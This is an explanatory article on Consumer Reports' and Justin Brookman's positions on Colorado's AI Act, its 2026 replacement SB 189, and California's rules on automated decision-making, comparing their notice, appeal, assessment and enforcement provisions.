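# Justin Brookman and Consumer Reports on state AI laws: Colorado's AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions

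## Who Justin Brookman is and which state laws are at issue

Justin Brookman directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumer protection laws. Part of that work concerns automated decisions, in which software decides, or helps decide, who gets a job, a mortgage, a home or an insurance policy. Colorado passed the first broad US law on the subject in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes and enforces rules under the state's main privacy law, adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025. Colorado's replacement law and California's rules both begin to apply on 1 January 2027.

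### Brookman and his colleagues

In May 2025 Brookman testified before a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on deepfakes. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) said he had been head of technology policy for seven years, which puts his start at around 2018. His Consumer Reports staff biography, *Justin Brookman*, still listed him as director in June 2026.

Before joining Consumer Reports, Brookman was policy director of the Office of Technology Research and Investigation at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. There he published research on topics such as cross-device tracking and helped start and investigate cases against online data brokers and others. Earlier, he ran the consumer privacy work of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. According to another Consumer Reports biography, he was also an assistant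 attorney general in New York and later chief of that office's Internet Bureau.

The New York job is relevant because only the state attorney general can enforce either of Colorado's laws. In 2019, Brookman testified for Consumer Reports on a privacy bill and welcomed letting individuals as well as regulators enforce it. Citing his time in the Internet Bureau, he argued that regulators alone lack the resources to police all the collection and sharing of data. The bill was about personal information, so his testimony is only indirect evidence of what he would want from a law on AI decisions.

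Consumer Reports has mostly spoken about Colorado's law through Grace Gedye, a policy analyst. She commented for the organisation when the legislature passed the 2024 law and when the governor signed it. She also sat on the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, whose job was to recommend changes to the law before it took effect. Later in 2024 Consumer Reports and other Colorado and national public interest groups sent legislators and the task force a letter setting out their organisations' position on which provisions to keep and which to change.

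Brookman's documented link to Colorado is through Gedye's work. In his Senate testimony he wrote that "we" had supported state legislation on automated decisions, and a footnote there cites her statement on the signing and mentions her seat on the task force. The ten most recent items on his Consumer Reports author page in March 2026, also titled *Justin Brookman*, cover topics such as surveillance pricing, the right to repair and scam advertisements, and none is about Colorado's AI law. This is consistent with Gedye having handled Colorado. Her statements are good evidence of the organisation's position in a policy area he directs, but they are not his words.

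Brookman has a more direct connection to the California rules. In March 2023, he and Matt Schwartz signed Consumer Reports' comments to California's privacy agency, which was then in the preliminary stage of its rulemaking on automated decisions.

In his 2025 testimony, Brookman briefly warned that people can rely too much on AI and hand critical decisions, such as hiring and eligibility for benefits, to systems poorly designed for the task. He also described "massive societal benefits" from AI and mentioned that Consumer Reports had used machine learning to find evidence of racial discrimination in car insurance prices. He recommended to the senators, among other things, that Congress not place a moratorium on state laws.

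### The problem, and the legal vocabulary

In 2021 the journalists Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann tested AI interview tools for *MIT Technology Review*. One tool gave high marks for English proficiency to a candidate who answered only in German. *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, an August 2025 position paper from Consumer Reports, includes the case. No real applicant lost a job in the test, but an employer that shortlisted people by this score would be selecting for something other than English proficiency, and a rejected applicant would have little chance of finding out.

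Consumer Reports bases its argument for legislation on that last point. People often do not know that software played a part in a decision or what information it used, and they may have no recourse if the information was wrong. The secrecy also makes existing consumer, civil rights and labour laws harder to enforce, which matters because the obvious objection to a new statute is that discrimination in hiring or lending is already illegal. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) reported in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that there is wide agreement that civil rights law already covers AI in theory, but that civil rights experts consider the law far behind the technology.

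Most of the terms used in the later disputes come from Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, a 2024 law also called the Colorado AI Act or SB 205. SB 205 defines a *consequential decision* as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight fields: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. California's rules use the term "significant decision" and cover fewer fields. In the interview example, the consequential decision is whether to hire or reject the applicant. The company that built the scoring tool is the *developer*, and the employer that uses it on applicants is the *deployer*, though an employer that builds its own tool is both.

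*Algorithmic discrimination* means any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The German-speaking candidate's high score would not count by itself, because an inaccurate tool is not necessarily discriminatory. The position paper describes a closer case, an algorithm that many hospitals used to pick out patients for additional care. It was meant to predict who would become sickest but instead predicted who would cost the most, and independent researchers found it biased against Black patients. Rice and colleagues read SB 205's definition as covering this kind of bias in principle, even when nobody intends it, because the words "or impact" appear to include disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms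 a protected group more than others.

California's rules and Colorado's 2026 law use the term *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT) instead of "artificial intelligence system". The two states define ADMT differently, which strongly affects which companies have to comply.

### What SB 205 would have required

SB 205 covered anyone doing business in Colorado who developed or used a "high-risk" AI system, meaning one that makes a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or is a substantial factor in making it. Unlike most state privacy laws, it applied regardless of a business's revenue or how much data it handled. Businesses that used these systems and had fewer than fifty full-time employees were exempt from some of the paperwork if they met further conditions, such as not training the system on their own data, but they still had to be open with the people affected. Insurers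 already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks under equivalent supervision.

The main duties were these:

- Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.
- Developers had to give deployers documentation on a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and evaluation for bias.
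- Deployers had to run a risk management programme for their high-risk systems.
- Deployers had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, at least once a year and after any substantial modification.
- Deployers had to tell a person, before the decision, that a high-risk system would make it or be a substantial factor in it.
- After an adverse decision, deployers had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong personal data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.
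- Developers and deployers had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed the risk of discrimination.
- A developer or deployer that learned that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general within ninety days.

A separate provision, not limited to high-risk systems, required any company offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers to disclose that the system was AI, unless this was obvious.

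### From SB 205 to January 2027

None of those duties ever took effect. The main dates are as follows:

- **May 2024.** Colorado's legislature passed SB 205 on 8 May and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, with most duties due to start on 1 February 2026. Consumer Reports commended the signing and asked legislators to strengthen the law before that date. Polis had reservations about its effect on innovation, as Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, noted.
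- **2025.** Negotiations over a revision failed, but legislators did postpone the law to June 2026. California's agency adopted its ADMT rules the same year, after its board took them up on 24 July.
- **December 2025.** The White House issued an executive order critical of state laws on algorithmic discrimination, part of the federal pressure that a law firm described in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).
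- **Spring 2026.** With a constitutional challenge from the AI company xAI pending, Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing SB 205, and a federal court made that pause an order. The court did not rule on the merits.
- **May 2026.** After six months of talks in a working group that Polis had convened, the sponsor of SB 205 introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 189). Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) dates the introduction to 1 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) dates final passage to 12 May. Polis signed the bill on 14 May.
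- **October 2026.** Colorado's Department of Law published interim draft rules for SB 189 on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October.
- **1 January 2027.** SB 189 and California's ADMT rules both begin to apply.

Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes SB 189 as repealing and reenacting the 2024 provisions "with new requirements". *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that the new law dropped the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. It kept mostly the parts that a rejected applicant would see: a notice beforehand, an explanation after a bad outcome, a chance to correct the data, and human review to the extent "commercially reasonable". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies where automated decision-making technology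 is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

In early December 2026, companies still had no duties under either SB 189 or California's ADMT rules. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both. Enforcement in Colorado is harder to predict. SB 189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January on what companies must disclose after an adverse decision. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, expected the final rules only shortly before that deadline. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and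 intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

The xAI case could also delay enforcement by the attorney general until after the duties begin. The court's order covered any law that replaced SB 205 in the 2026 session, and it barred enforcement for violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, xAI had until 11 June 2026 to file that request against SB 189.

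### What Consumer Reports asks for

The August 2025 position paper dates from the period when SB 205 was late but still on the books. Consumer Reports described the Colorado law as "baseline accountability" and observed that California's rules contained some similar provisions but applied to far fewer uses of the technology. It then set out what it supports in state and federal law:

1. Companies should have to test their products for bias, accuracy and compliance with existing laws, before the products reach the market and periodically afterwards.
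2. Companies should have to give consumers "actionable information" about how ADMT influences a consequential decision, both before and after the decision.
3. Consumers should be able to correct and appeal consequential decisions.
4. Enforcement should be robust, either through a private right of action, which lets an affected person sue the company directly, or through well-funded state offices.

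The paper has no named author and lists Gedye as its contact, so these are the organisation's demands. They overlap with what Brookman told the Senate in writing three months earlier, that Consumer Reports had supported requiring developers to explain how their systems work and account for potential bias. As evidence of public backing, a July 2025 joint paper from Consumer Reports (2025) and other groups cited the organisation's own survey of more than 2,000 US adults. Overwhelming majorities wanted explanations and a right to correct the data when AI drives a hiring decision. The finding is about hiring, and it supports the second and third demands much more than those on testing or lawsuits.

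SB 205 came close to meeting the demands on information, correction and appeal but fell short on testing. Deployers had to assess their systems for discrimination, but Rice and colleagues pointed out that the law set no explicit testing or auditing requirements, and some civil society advocates feared that this left companies too free to declare their own systems fair. SB 205 also ruled out private lawsuits. The fourth demand contains an "or", so a state attorney general with enough money and staff would satisfy it without any right to sue. Gedye had emphasized public enforcement from the start. In Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, from May 2024, she called SB 205 "a step in the right direction" that would need aggressive enforcement to deter companies from reading it in bad faith.

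## Which automated decisions should count, and what people should be told

Most of the software at issue scores or ranks people, and a manager, loan officer or landlord then makes the decision. Each law needs a rule for how much the software has to contribute to that decision before a company owes anyone a notice or an explanation. California and Colorado differ more on this rule than on the rights they give people.

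### How much the software has to contribute

Colorado's SB 205 set a low threshold for treating an AI system's output as a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. The output counted if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Any prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision also counted. Neither test would have required proof that the output changed the result.

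Colorado's SB 189 uses the phrase "materially influence", which means that the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. A company could argue that a score did not affect the outcome if the manager read it and disregarded it, which would have been harder to argue under SB 205. But the new definition lists ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome, so it probably still covers most scoring tools. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thought the definition so broad that the qualifier could be "functionally meaningless". The attorney general may adopt rules to clarify the definition, including presumptions and examples.

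California started from a middle position and then narrowed it. Under rules its privacy agency formally proposed in November 2024, technology counted if it executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it by producing output that was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The software did not have to be sophisticated. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a spreadsheet that a business uses to work out what its best managers have in common and then to pick junior employees for promotion.

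Consumer Reports already considered "key factor" too weak. In *Comments of Consumer Reports*, dated 19 February 2025 and co-signed by Brookman, Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025) pointed out that an employer could describe a score as one of a handful of factors and so not a key one. Two managers at the same company might also give the same score different weight, leaving it unclear whether the company had to comply. They also cited research on New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools and has similar wording. Researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had found extremely low compliance, which they attributed partly to employers' freedom to decide that they did not "substantially" rely on the tool.

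Brookman and his co-authors wanted California to use a definition from its own State Administrative Manual, which covers scores, classifications and recommendations that "assist or replace" human discretion and materially affect people. They thought the rules should apply whenever the technology could change the outcome, which is close to the test in SB 205.

The agency did the opposite. Under its May 2025 draft, technology counts only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, "substantially replaces" means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The final version was largely unchanged, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

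Mondaq's *New CCPA Regulations* also describes a three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, actually review it to make the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on their own analysis. Someone who only clicks "approve" would fail this test, but a manager who takes the score seriously and could overrule it would pass. The system would then be exempt.

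Business groups had argued that the earlier proposal went beyond the agency's powers. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, also objected that the proposal encroached on efforts by the legislature and the governor to strike a balance. Consumer Reports answered that the privacy statute requires the agency to regulate access and opt-out rights for automated decision-making technology, "including profiling", and defines profiling as any automated processing that evaluates a person. This wording supports a broad reading, but it does not settle how much a human has to do before a decision stops being automated.

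### The "narrow procedural task"

SB 205 exempted AI systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" but did not define the phrase. When the governor signed the law, Consumer Reports objected that companies might describe screening out résumés or scoring college applications as such a task.

The statute's structure gives this objection some weight. SB 205 also exempted calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but not when they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The exemption for procedural tasks had no such condition. A court might well have refused to treat rejecting a job applicant as procedural, but the company would have been the first to decide whether it was.

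SB 189 keeps the phrase but closes most of the gap by exempting a narrow procedural task only if it neither generates a prediction or inference about a consumer nor materially influences the decision. A tool that scores résumés doesn't qualify, because it generates a prediction or inference and usually influences the decision as well. But SB 189 also exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. This exemption may prove more important than the old one, because a summary can leave out an applicant's best qualification without producing a score.

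### Whether a human reviewer is enough

In May 2025 Brookman and two colleagues objected to California's new definition in *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman, 2025). They argued that minimal human oversight is no substitute for telling people that software is involved, because companies have an incentive to rush the review and because people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to treat automated systems as authoritative and defer to them even when they seem to be malfunctioning.

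Their evidence on rushing comes from health insurance, where many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. They cite the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the insurer Cigna had a system that let doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Documents indicated that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. In a second investigation, ProPublica reported that Cigna tracked its medical directors' productivity on a dashboard and that at least one doctor was warned that she would lose her job if she did not work faster.

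The Cigna case is good evidence that a legally required human review can shrink to almost nothing when the company controls the pace. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, since a doctor who has 1.2 seconds for a case has little time to be swayed by the software. It also does not show that California's test is badly worded, because doctors who never opened a file would probably fail it. Insurance decisions are outside California's rules anyway, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Detecting failures is a harder problem than wording the test, because the company first judges whether its own reviewers pass, and a person who never receives a notice has little reason to ask.

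The comments also describe two hiring tools that journalists tested in 2021. Retorio's assessment of an applicant changed when the applicant put on glasses or a headscarf, or when a painting or a bookshelf appeared in the background. Curious Thing's tool gave high marks for English to answers in German. Employers often use such systems to make recommendations to hiring managers, so the comments argue that applicants would probably not be told about them under the May definition.

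These tests show that products on sale to employers could respond to things irrelevant to the job, and the headscarf result raises an obvious concern about religious discrimination. But the tests cover two products as they were in 2021, and the findings that the comments report are about the tools' scores, not what hiring managers did with them. A manager who played the German interview would have noticed the problem within seconds. The claim that managers often don't notice problems, or don't trust their own judgement when they do, depends on research on automation bias, for which the comments cite a single law review article from 2008. None of this evidence shows how often human reviewers catch bad scores. The argument for disclosure doesn't need that figure, because a notice is inexpensive and applicants are well placed to spot some errors, but an argument that human review is worthless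 would need much more evidence.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

In Consumer Reports' May 2024 survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,022 US adults, 83% said they would want to know what information about them an algorithm had used to help decide whether they got a job interview. In a similar scenario, 91% wanted the chance to correct wrong information. The survey does not measure how many people would use these rights or how often doing so would change a decision. Gedye and colleagues themselves expected that many people would not bother to request an explanation.

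The table compares the rights in the two Colorado laws with those in California's final rule, as DLA Piper and Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describe it.

| Right | SB 205 (never applied) | SB 189 | California's final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Direct notice, with the system's purpose and a plain description | Notice that the technology is in use; a prominent public posting is enough | Purpose, categories of personal information, outputs, role of humans, and the person's rights |
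| Opt-out | None of its own | None | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, without a request | The software's role, within 30 days; further details on request | On request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions | Through the state's general privacy law |
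| Appeal to a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | As an alternative to the opt-out |

Consumer Reports got one improvement to the pre-use notice. In February 2025 it asked California to make businesses explain what happens to people who opt out. A renter who can refuse AI screening, for instance, needs to know whether the landlord will still read her application or drop it. The agency added this requirement to the May draft, and Brookman and his co-authors welcomed it. Colorado moved towards telling people less. Under SB 189, an employer can post a link near its application form that discloses that it uses the technology and where to ask for more information, without saying what the software is for.

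In its February comments, Consumer Reports supported letting a business refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a human. It did not think people should be able to opt out of credit scores, and it accepted that a separate process would sometimes be impractical. SB 205 would have required companies to tell people, where applicable, about their existing right under the Colorado Privacy Act to opt out of profiling for important decisions. SB 189 drops this requirement.

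Explanations were a bigger concern. The February comments called for businesses to send them automatically after an adverse decision. California's draft at the time made people request one, though businesses had to remind them of their right to do so. The agency then removed the reminder requirement. In their May comments, Gedye and colleagues argued that a company could automate the reminder and send everyone the same text. The April draft had set a deadline of 15 business days, early enough for someone to challenge a mistaken firing before losing much pay.

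They also cited a September 2024 Consumer Reports survey that asked people whether their state had a law on how companies use personal data. About 54% did not know whether it did, and another 25% thought there was a law but did not know if it was state or federal. The sample was national and the question was not about automated decisions, but people who do not know that a privacy law exists are unlikely to send a request under it.

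In its February comments, Consumer Reports also asked that companies be required to give the range of any score, because a "risk score of three" is useless to someone who does not know whether the scale runs to five or to a hundred. It wanted companies to disclose which personal information mattered most and where it came from. SB 205 came fairly close. A company would have had to state its main reasons, how far and in what way the AI system contributed, and the type and sources of the data. SB 189 no longer mentions reasons. The company must describe the decision and the part the technology played in it, but has to give the categories and sources of data only on request. Unless the attorney general's rules require more, a rejected applicant could learn that software had ranked her but not why she ranked low.

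The right to correct data helps when a file contains a mistake, such as a wrong employment date or another person's eviction. It would not have helped with Retorio, because the glasses and the bookshelf were really there and the fault was in what the software inferred from them. SB 189 does not require companies to correct scores or predictions, so a person with this kind of complaint has to rely on human review.

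The February comments endorsed detailed conditions for appeals, set out in a joint letter by 56 organisations and individuals. The reviewer would have to be trained, could not have taken part in the original decision and would be protected from dismissal for doing the job properly. The company would have to give written reasons, and if the reviewer found that the decision had infringed the person's rights, the company would have fourteen days to remedy it. Several of these conditions address the kind of pressure reported at Cigna.

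SB 189 includes some of this. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But the reviewer can be someone already involved in the case, and the company does not have to give written reasons for upholding its decision. The duty applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. An employer that rejects thousands of applicants for each vacancy will presumably argue that reviewing each rejection is not commercially reasonable.

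A year earlier, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) proposed a blunter limit. It would have barred appeals against competitive or time-limited decisions, and hiring is usually both. The bill failed, and SB 189 contains no such exclusion.

### Trade secrets

All these rights depend on what a company may keep secret. SB 205 let deployers withhold trade secrets but required them to tell the consumer and give a basis for withholding them. SB 189 only requires them to tell the consumer. California's May 2025 draft added exemptions for trade secrets and security to both the pre-use notice and the right to an explanation.

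Consumer Reports objected in both states. In Colorado, it said companies should not be able to decide for themselves to withhold crucial information or hide evidence of discrimination. In California, Brookman and his co-authors noted that the notice had to explain how the technology processes personal information to make the decision, which categories of information affect the output, and what type of output it generates. A company can provide all of this without revealing its code or model weights. They argued that any large employer would expect the same information from a vendor before buying a hiring tool.

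They also recalled Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who cited trade secrets to explain why she had not told investors and journalists that the company was using other firms' equipment. The example shows how a trade-secret claim can hide a defect, but it isn't evidence of how often makers of hiring tools use such claims that way.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the exemptions. The choice of inputs may account for much of a scoring method's value, and anything a company tells every applicant will also reach its competitors. Applicants who know the inputs may tailor their answers to them. Consumer Reports accepted a version of this argument in February, when it wrote that companies might have "legible competitive reasons" for not publishing every part of a full risk assessment. It added that the statute already protected businesses from having to reveal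 trade secrets. If that protection extends to notices and explanations, deleting the exemptions from the rules would achieve less than Consumer Reports hoped.

Neither side wants source code, so the disagreement is mostly about who decides whether something as general as "facial expressions" or "tone of voice" is a secret. SB 205 would at least have required companies to give a basis for withholding information, leaving a written claim that the attorney general could examine. Under SB 189, the consumer learns only that something was withheld.

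### One job applicant under the three laws

Suppose an employer records video interviews and software scores each one from 0 to 100. A manager looks at the scores and some of the recordings and decides whom to invite back. One applicant scores 41 and is rejected.

The software would have counted under SB 205 because the score assisted the manager and could have altered the outcome. The applicant would have had every right in the table except the opt-out. The employer's best argument against coverage would have been that the scoring was a narrow procedural task.

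SB 189 very probably covers the same facts, since it names scoring as a form of influence. The employer could still argue that this manager ignored the score. If that argument fails, the applicant gets a notice, which may be just a link on the application page. Within thirty days, she also gets an account of the software's role. She then has to ask for the rest, including human review.

In California, the software is not ADMT if the manager understands the score, reviews it and is free to depart from it. The applicant then gets no notice, opt-out or explanation under these rules, even if her score of 41 decided the matter. But if the employer set the software to reject everyone below 50 before the manager looks at anything, no human took part in her rejection and the rules apply. She should have received a notice and, unless another exception applied, either an opt-out or an appeal. She can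 also request an explanation. Both employers may have bought the same product, and an applicant who hears nothing cannot tell which kind of employer rejected her.

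## Company self-assessments and enforcement

Notices, explanations and appeals mostly help people after a decision has gone wrong. SB 205 also tried to prevent bad decisions by requiring companies to check their own systems for discrimination. Consumer Reports supported this idea in Colorado and California, but it doubted that companies would check thoroughly unless someone outside the company could review the results.

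### The duty of care in SB 205

SB 205's duty of "reasonable care" used the language of negligence law, so a company whose system produced a discriminatory outcome would probably not have been in breach if it had taken sensible precautions. As passed, the bill also limited a developer's duty to the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. A company that sold software for screening tenants would not have been responsible if a customer used it to screen job applicants.

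The impact assessment was the main record of that care. The act as published (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required a deployer to analyse whether its system posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and say what it had done about the risk. The deployer also had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, data, outputs, performance metrics and monitoring after launch. Separately, it had to review each system at least once a year to make sure it was not causing discrimination.

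Deployers had to include all this information only to the extent that they reasonably knew it or could get it. A landlord who buys screening software knows mostly what the vendor discloses, and SB 205 let vendors withhold trade secrets. The landlord's assessment could easily have just repeated the vendor's description of its product.

Companies also did not have to file their assessments with anyone. The attorney general could demand one, and the company then had up to ninety days to hand it over, but the public could not get it through an open records request. A business with fewer than fifty employees could skip the assessment only if, among other conditions, it showed consumers any comparable assessment the developer had given it. Someone applying to a small landlord might therefore have seen more than someone applying to a large one.

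A company that completed the listed steps would have received a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise. SB 205 also offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. To use it, a company had to show that it otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, a note for companies from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, presented these "strong safe harbors" as good news. Neither protection would have applied in a lawsuit under existing civil rights law.

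Such protections make sense because a company that tests for bias and finds it creates a record that could hurt it in court. Without a reward for testing, the company may prefer not to know. But under SB 205, companies could earn the protection by completing steps that did not explicitly include testing. A company with a thin assessment could have claimed the presumption, leaving the attorney general to show why the assessment was inadequate.

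In a December 2024 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports and twelve other groups asked Colorado's policymakers to change this. Brookman did not sign the letter. The groups wanted to keep the impact assessments but have companies test for validity (whether a tool measures what it is supposed to) and for the risk of breaking consumer protection, labour and civil rights laws. They also wanted to remove "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and defences and to ban the sale or use of discriminatory systems. A ban would presumably have been stricter than a duty of care, because a careful company would still have broken the law if its system discriminated.

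### What SB 189 removed

In SB 189, the legislature instead dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the notices that companies would have had to send the attorney general when they discovered discrimination, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It also dropped the presumption and the defence that the coalition disliked, but only because the duty they weakened no longer exists.

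SB 189 still requires developers to give deployers documentation describing the system's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and how to monitor it, but not how they evaluated it for discrimination. Deployers must keep records for three years to show that they complied with the rules on notices, corrections and human review, but they could satisfy SB 189 without testing their systems for bias.

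Companies still have some reason to test their systems for discrimination. SB 189 confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it divides responsibility according to how much each was at fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception that protects developers whose customers use a system in unintended ways. A vendor that cannot shift its liability to its customers should care more about whether its product discriminates. But this incentive depends on rejected applicants finding out enough to sue, and the disclosures SB 189 requires don't include how the software treated other applicants.

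### The tenant-screening example

California kept company assessments, and Consumer Reports made its most detailed criticism of them in response to that state's rules. The privacy agency's proposed rules required risk assessments from several kinds of businesses, including those that sold personal data, processed sensitive data or used automated technology for significant decisions. In February 2025 comments that Brookman co-signed, Gedye and colleagues praised this broad reach. They thought assessments could make businesses confront dangers early if someone enforced the requirement.

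They worried that a business could answer every question without revealing anything. The draft asked for the "logic" of the technology, along with its assumptions and limitations. A landlord using tenant-screening software, they wrote, might reply that the logic is to assess tenants' suitability for the property or their ability to pay rent. The landlord might list as assumptions that the chosen criteria are relevant and will produce better tenants. These statements answer the questions, but they would fit any screening product, including one that doesn't work.

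The draft required businesses to tell consumers the "key parameters" that affected the system's output, but did not require them in the assessment, even though the assessment was supposed to give the agency more detail.

The comments proposed a remedy with several parts, which would work as follows:

1. The business would identify the key parameters in its assessment and give any evidence that they are relevant to the decision. The landlord might have to write that the software counts old eviction filings, for instance, and then produce whatever evidence there is that such filings predict unpaid rent.
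2. The business would publish an abridged assessment. The draft already called for an abridged version, but only for the agency, and it no longer had to explain why the harms did or did not outweigh the benefits. Consumer Reports wanted this explanation back.
3. If the agency had cause to conclude that the benefits did not outweigh the costs, it could demand more documents or evidence.
4. If it then found probable cause to believe that the business was violating the statute, it could hold a hearing.
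5. If the hearing confirmed the violation, the agency could order the business to restrict the processing or stop it.

The last three steps have an unusual legal basis. Under California's privacy statute, the goal of risk assessments is "restricting or prohibiting" processing whose risks to consumers' privacy outweigh its benefits. According to the comments, sixteen other states require similar assessments without any such language, so a business there can record an unjustifiable harm and continue the processing. The draft did prohibit processing that failed the test, but Consumer Reports argued that a business would play down the risks if it alone did the weighing.

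One argument for publication was that the agency was unlikely to have the resources to review even the abridged assessments closely, and researchers and consumers could do some of the work. As evidence of what happens when nobody checks, the comments cited two industry reports on privacy opt-outs. DataGrail found that 75% of websites did not comply with an opt-out signal sent by the user's browser, and Privado found that 76% of the most visited US websites did not honour such signals. Those figures are about a different duty, but anyone can test whether a website obeys an opt-out signal, and companies are unlikely to take more care over a document that outsiders never see.

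The first step seems easiest to defend, since it only requires a business to write down what it should already know. A landlord with no evidence could still comply, but the lack of evidence would be visible. The hearing is more contentious. The statute weighs "risks to privacy", and a business could argue that software that is merely bad at choosing tenants creates no such risk. Consumer Reports' wording was also tougher than the statute's. It referred to "costs" in general and would have allowed an order when costs and benefits were equal.

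### What California did with these proposals

The May 2025 draft weakened the prohibition instead of giving the agency a way to enforce it. The earlier text banned processing whose risks outweighed its benefits, while the new text only described restricting or prohibiting such processing as the "goal" of an assessment. Gedye and colleagues, again including Brookman, asked whether a business that found greater risks than benefits would have to do anything. They proposed the hearing procedure a second time.

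The new wording came almost directly from the statute, which made it attractive for an agency that business groups had accused of exceeding its powers. But the comments objected that the draft "merely restates" the goal, when the statute directs the agency to issue rules that serve it.

The same draft deleted a separate duty to test biometric systems. The earlier version required a business that used physical or biological profiling for a significant decision to evaluate whether the profiling worked as intended and did not unlawfully discriminate, and to have policies to ensure this. According to the comments, an employer using Retorio, the interview tool that journalists had tested, would probably have had to do its own assessment of the software, which might have revealed the faults the journalists found.

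They gave two further examples. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops. According to the FTC's complaint, employees acting on false matches had followed customers, searched them and accused them of shoplifting in front of friends and family. In 2021, fourteen Uber couriers gave *Wired* evidence that Uber's identity check had failed to recognise their faces, and some of them lost their jobs.

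The Uber case is the closer fit because the failed check affected people's work, though fourteen couriers are too few to show how often the software failed. The Rite Aid case shows how much damage an unchecked system can do, and that a regulator could act without a specific testing rule, but only after the harm had occurred. A duty to test beforehand would have been a small burden compared with that harm, at least for a company that already had the data.

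### Who enforces the law

Colorado gave only the attorney general the power to enforce its two laws. An early Senate committee amendment to SB 205 referred to actions by "the attorney general or a district attorney" (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001*, 2024), but the signed act left district attorneys out. The December 2024 coalition wanted to restore district attorneys' role and let consumers sue.

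SB 189 treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If a violation seems fixable, the attorney general must send the company a notice and give it sixty days to fix the problem before suing. The attorney general can skip this step for companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

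This is a weaker incentive than the defence in SB 205. To use that defence, a company had to discover the violation itself and follow a recognised risk framework, whereas under SB 189 it can wait for the attorney general's letter. A company that failed to provide a notice may be able to cure the violation simply by posting one, which does not help an applicant who was turned down for a job months earlier. The act does not say whether a cure must include any remedy for people already affected.

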